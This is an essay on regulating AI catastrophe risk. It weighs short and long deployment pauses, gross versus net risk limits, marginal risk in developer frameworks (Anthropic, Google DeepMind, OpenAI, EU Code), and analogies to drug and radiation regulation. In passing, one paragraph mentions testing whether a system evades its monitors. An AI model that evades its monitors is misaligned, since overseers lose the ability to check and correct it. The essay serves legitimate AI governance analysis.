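A four-month delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces AI risk only slightly. Suppose a government would otherwise launch a system with a 10% risk, and AI would end the background hazard. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk to 9.97%. At a hazard of 1% a year, the risk has to fall to 9.7%. In Bostrom's simplest model, where waiting is harmful because people die in the meantime, it has to fall to about 9.2%.

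Safety progress of 10% a year would lower the risk to just under 9.7% in four months. That is easily enough in the first case and barely enough in the second, but not enough in Bostrom's. To justify the delay in his case, it would have to come when safety research was unusually productive, or lead to discoveries that wouldn't have happened otherwise. These figures somewhat overstate the loss from waiting, because the proposed rule restricts only the use of a new model in AI research. Doctors and scientists could use the model in the meantime if the developer released it.

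If a government would refuse a system with a 10% risk, a small improvement during a pause won't change its decision. With the 7.2% cut-off from the one-sided example, a risk falling by 10% of its value each year would take more than three years to get low enough. A test that ruled out the high estimates could lower the risk faster, but 60 days of passes on tests like those in Bostrom's model would not lower it enough. A short pause is more likely to give the government a reason to refuse the system than a reason to permit it.

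According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that Anthropic's six-week training delay had allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lifland estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so getting this work done seems to require giving up little progress. But the number of fixes doesn't show how far catastrophe risk fell, because thousands of minor repairs could matter less than one discovery about a model's goals.

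The rules for a delay affect what people learn from it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers register each version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Developers could continue training in the meantime, because having to stop would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The testing period may have to grow as models improve, because problems that arise in very long tasks, or when many AI agents work together, are hard to find quickly.

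#### Longer pauses and how they can fail

Other critics think the proposal is far too modest. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If p is around 10% and AI doesn't reliably reduce other dangers, the simple model justifies waiting for decades, which supports the critics.

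That model assumes a pause works as intended, but Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computing power could keep growing while AI training stops, which would make progress more sudden when training resumes. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept another one later. Bostrom thinks a leading developer avoids many of these problems if it pauses by using up its own lead, but he puts current leads at a few months.

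A pause can also end either on a fixed date or when the system meets a safety standard. A fixed pause may end before anyone has learned enough, while a conditional one may never end, because officials can decide each year that waiting another year would be safer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A reasonable compromise is a short fixed pause that an agency can extend if it publishes what it still needs to know and how the extra time would help it find out. Amodei's proposal already lets an agency extend the wait, but a law would also need to require the agency to publish those reasons.

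## Fixed limits on catastrophe risk when AI also reduces other risks

If a pause ends once a system is safe enough, someone has to decide how safe is safe enough. The simplest standard is a fixed limit, such as no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. With a fixed limit, the government doesn't have to compare permitting the system with refusing it, which is attractive when so much of that comparison is uncertain. But it still has to choose between limiting gross risk, which is the risk that AI itself causes, and net risk, which is the change in total catastrophe risk after counting the risks that AI removes.

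### What each limit measures

In the illustrative model, gross risk is p, regardless of the background risk or how much of it AI removes. If p is between 0.5% and 10%, the system fails a 1% gross limit whether the government uses the top of the range or the middle, 5.25%. With either estimate, it would fail even if the background risk were 90% and AI removed all of it. It passes only if the government relies on the most favourable estimates of p.

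Net risk takes more work to calculate. If the government refuses, the total chance of a catastrophe is r. If it permits, a catastrophe happens unless the world escapes both hazards, so the total is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − k)r). Subtracting r gives

net change = p(1 − (1 − k)r) − kr.

The first term is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the remaining dangers would not have caused one. The second is the background risk that AI removes. The benefit b doesn't appear because the limit applies only to catastrophe risk.

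Suppose r is between 1% and 20% and k is between 0.5 and 0.8. Total risk then falls by 15.5 percentage points if p is lowest and r and k are highest, and rises by 9.5 points if p is highest and r and k are lowest. The government therefore can't apply a rule that total risk may not rise until it also chooses a rule for handling ranges, and the result depends on which rule it chooses.

| Rule for the range | k from 0.5 to 0.8 | k from 0 to 0.8 |
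|---|---|---|
| Largest possible rise | Fail (+9.5 points) | Fail (+9.9 points) |
| Highest total with AI against highest total without it | Pass (19% against 20%) | Fail (28% against 20%) |
| Middle of every range | Pass (−1.8 points) | Fail (+0.7 points) |
| Largest rise against largest fall | Pass (9.5 against 15.5) | Pass (9.9 against 15.5) |
| Agreement in every admissible world | No verdict | No verdict |

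So a net limit brings back the disagreement between decision rules that a fixed limit seemed to avoid. The result also depends on the size of the limit. If the government let total risk rise by up to one point, the +0.7 in the table would pass instead of failing.

The government could instead cap total risk at 1%, but then refusing the system could also break the cap, because the background risk alone might be 20%.

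### The case for counting only AI's own risk

Many people think that imposing a risk is worse than failing to remove one. A chemical company that poisoned a river couldn't excuse itself by paying for a hospital, even if the hospital saved more people than the poison killed. On this view, an AI developer can't justify risking a catastrophe by making pandemics less likely.

The principle has exceptions. The oral polio vaccine very rarely causes the paralysis it is meant to prevent, sometimes in people who never took it, but governments have used it for decades because it prevents far more paralysis than it causes. The distinction is also weaker for a state than for a company. Given the duty to protect life that Druzin and colleagues describe, a state can't excuse its failure to stop a preventable pandemic by saying that someone else caused it.

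A more practical argument is that developers could pass a net test by citing speculative benefits. A developer who persuaded a regulator that its system would halve a 20% background risk could pass with a p of 11%. At that level of background risk, raising k by 0.1 allows roughly two more percentage points of AI risk. Developers can also understate p, which could get them past a gross limit too. But regulators can at least test whether a system helps people make weapons or evades its monitors, while nobody can test how many wars it will prevent.

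The people who bear the risk may also not be those who benefit. This objection is weakest for extinction, since an AI catastrophe and a pandemic that killed everyone would have the same victims. It is stronger for smaller disasters, because a vaccine designed with AI might reach rich countries first. And if most of the danger comes soon after launch, people alive now bear it, while much of the protection goes to people not yet born.

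### How a gross limit can raise total risk

Suppose everyone agrees that p is 2%, r is 20% and k is 0.5. The system fails a 1% gross limit, so the government refuses it, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%. With the system, it would have been 11.8%. The limit avoids a 2% risk from the system but leaves total risk more than eight percentage points higher. If the government set the limit because catastrophes are terrible, it is hard to see why it should ignore the larger risk.

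A gross limit can also be too permissive, because it ignores any increase in other risks (a negative k). A system with a p of 0.9% would pass, but if it also raised a background risk from 20% to 30%, total risk would rise by more than ten percentage points. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by counting AI-assisted attacks in p. Less direct effects, such as an arms race set off by the system, are easier to miss.

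A gross limit on each system also has Vredenburgh's problem of scope. If each of 50 systems carried an independent 1% risk, all of them would pass a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 40%. Some US agencies ignore a catastrophic risk merely because its probability is below an arbitrary threshold, and Phillips-Robins proposes that they stop doing so. A limit is safer if systems above it can't be permitted and developers still have to reduce risks below it.

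### What developers and the EU currently test

The companies' rules for accepting risk require an "acceptable" level of risk, or an argument that benefits justify the risk, without setting a numerical limit such as 1%. The rules differ in what they let the developer count.

Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which was close to a gross limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that commitment. The company's reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

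Anthropic can also argue that other companies' models would pose much of the same risk anyway. If it relies on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must analyse its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

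A stricter test still applies in one situation. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. This is close to a gross limit, but it applies only when the company can't cite anyone else's model as a reason to proceed.

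In the first of these reports, published in February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from its main threats to be low and concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it described include safety methods that other developers can copy, advice to policymakers and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks. Anthropic didn't quantify these benefits or weigh them against a probability of catastrophe, so an outsider would find it hard to say how much more risk they could justify.

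Some of those benefits are claims about k. If competitors copy Anthropic's safeguards, their models become less dangerous, which lowers a risk that would exist without Anthropic. But the report also says that the company's models speed up its competitors, and that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. A net test would need an estimate of that effect, even if only a range.

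Benefits can also affect how strong the safeguards are. In its February report, Anthropic considered whether to extend its strictest protections to every use that might help an expert team create a new biological weapon. Doing so could hold back useful life sciences research, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether reducing the risk to a very low level would justify that loss to society. Under a gross limit, the loss would not affect the decision.

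Anthropic reached the same favourable verdict on its own work in August. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees arguments on both sides but objects that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about the question. That objection seems right, and it is a reason to have someone else decide, whichever risk the test measures.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model as acceptable if its capabilities reach none of the listed danger levels. If a model reaches a level for misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, Google DeepMind has to bring the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing it. In judging this, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. The corresponding test for models that could speed up AI research doesn't mention other companies' models.

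Google DeepMind's test explicitly compares risks with benefits at only one point. The company normally has to protect a dangerous model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, but it can accept weaker protection if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It is odd to make the comparison only here, because an open release is the decision that a developer can least easily reverse.

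OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closest to a gross test. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, and its rules for accepting risk don't weigh benefits. The rules cover much smaller disasters than the catastrophe in the illustrative model, starting with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, it has sometimes assumed that the model does, which is a worst-case rule for one part of the problem.

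OpenAI also still uses a separate set of rules, its *Preparedness Framework*. Under these rules, OpenAI cannot release a model with a "high" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. According to Fortune (2025), the April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code commit to keeping the systemic risks "stemming from their models" acceptable. That wording describes gross risk, but each developer writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. The code's opening principles endorse precaution where the science is incomplete. They also encourage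 targeted safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's use in medicine. This advice is compatible with a test of gross risk, because a better-targeted safeguard preserves benefits without anyone having to trade them against risk.

All these tests also need a rule for handling ranges of risk estimates. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate for a catastrophe from newly designed biological or chemical weapons, and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000. Even before separating out AI's share of that danger, the high estimate is above a limit of 1% per decade and the lowest is below it.

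### Why risk relative to other models is not net risk

Developers use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. It is easy to confuse with net risk. Both are calculated by subtracting from a gross figure, but marginal risk excludes the risk that would exist anyway, while net risk deducts the risk that the system removes.

In the illustrative model, the background risk r includes the risk from a competitor's AI that stays available after a refusal. If a new system removes none of that risk, the net change in risk is p(1 − r), which can be tiny but can't be negative. The claim that "other models are just as dangerous" is therefore a reason to think that the new system adds little risk, not that it makes anyone safer.

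Marginal tests can also permit a situation that nobody would choose. Suppose ten companies have similar models, and the chance of an engineered pandemic is 10% if at least one of the models is available. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not change the risk, so all ten pass the test. If all ten withdrew their models, the 10% risk would disappear. The first company to release such a model couldn't have used this argument, but its release would have let the other nine use it.

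Anthropic's February report provides a good check on this by also estimating "absolute" risk, meaning the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example with ten companies, that figure is 10% for each. Anthropic's policy also commits it to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited.

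Another safeguard is to compare new models against a fixed baseline. OpenAI assesses whether a model gives novices meaningfully more help with known biological and chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic makes a similar comparison for new weapons, using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A competitor's latest release therefore can't make a new model look less capable, though it may still affect the decision whether to accept the risk.

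Marginal risk is still useful information, because a government that ignored it would overestimate what blocking a model achieves. If a dangerous model is already free to download, blocking an equally dangerous one protects nobody. But a low marginal risk is a much better reason for an agreement that covers every developer than for letting each one proceed.

### Comparisons with medicine and radiation

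Drug regulators use a kind of net test, approving a medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it. They therefore accept far more dangerous side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. A drug that killed 2% of patients but halved a 20% risk of dying from their disease would have the same risk figures as the AI system that failed the gross limit, and regulators might well approve it.

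They could do so because the maker would have shown the benefit in trials, and because the patients who face the danger also stand to gain and can refuse the treatment. AI developers can't yet show a comparable reduction in other catastrophes, and people can't opt out of an AI catastrophe.

Radiation protection combines the two approaches. The justification principle of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, is that a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Operators must then keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Planned activities, such as running a nuclear power station, are also subject to a limit of 1 millisievert a year for members of the public, less than half of what an average person receives from natural sources.

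A government can therefore count cleaner air as a reason to build a nuclear power station instead of a coal plant. But the operator can't justify exposing the neighbours to more than the dose limit on the grounds that coal would have killed more of them. The dose limits don't apply to patients having scans or radiotherapy, because they receive the benefit as well as the dose.

AI is more like the power station than the scan, since it exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to. This supports using a gross limit as well as a test of benefits. But the comparison is imperfect, because a power station can usually meet its limit by adding shielding. If nobody knows how to bring an AI system's risk below 1%, the limit is a ban, and the government has to consider the other risks that would remain without AI to reduce them.

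### A gross ceiling with a narrow exception

One compromise is to keep the gross ceiling but allow a system to exceed it if it is certain to remove at least as much risk as it adds. Suppose the ordinary ceiling is 1%, and a system that qualifies for the exception may have a p of up to 2%. Its total effect would have to be zero or better in every admissible world, and this is the case if

k ≥ [p/(1 − p)] / [r/(1 − r)].

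The same formula gave the break-even offset when AI worked as insurance, but the government now has to use the bottom of r's range instead of the top, and an offset reduces risk the least there. If r is at least 5%, a system with a p of 2% must remove at least 39% of r. If r could be as low as 1%, no system with a p above 1% can qualify, even if it eliminates every other danger. A developer who wanted the exception would first have to help show that the world is fairly dangerous without AI.

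Demonstrating the offset is even harder. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, catastrophes happen about once in a thousand years, so nobody could observe that AI had halved the rate. Regulators would have to measure things such as how much sooner a system detects an outbreak or how quickly it leads to a tested vaccine, and then estimate the effect on catastrophe risk. The written case that Phillips-Robins wants alongside the numbers would be especially valuable here, because outsiders could challenge each step in the argument from a faster vaccine to a lower risk of catastrophe.

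A guarantee also has to cover what happens after approval. A developer can sign a contract to give public-health laboratories access for 20 years, but it can't promise that governments will build vaccine factories or act on early warnings. Permission should therefore lapse if the protection doesn't arrive. This requires that the developer can still withdraw the system, which rules out models with downloadable weights.

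The regulator must also avoid counting the same protection twice. If one system halves a 20% background risk, a second system that halves the remaining risk removes only five percentage points, although its developer could have claimed ten by applying first. The regulator should grant the exception only if no safer tool or policy could provide the same protection.

The most plausible candidate for the exception is a specialised vaccine-design system that only vetted laboratories can use, and whose risk is slightly above the ceiling because someone might steal it. A general system wouldn't qualify on present evidence, since its k could be zero or negative. Its developer could still build the specialised system and apply for an exception for it.
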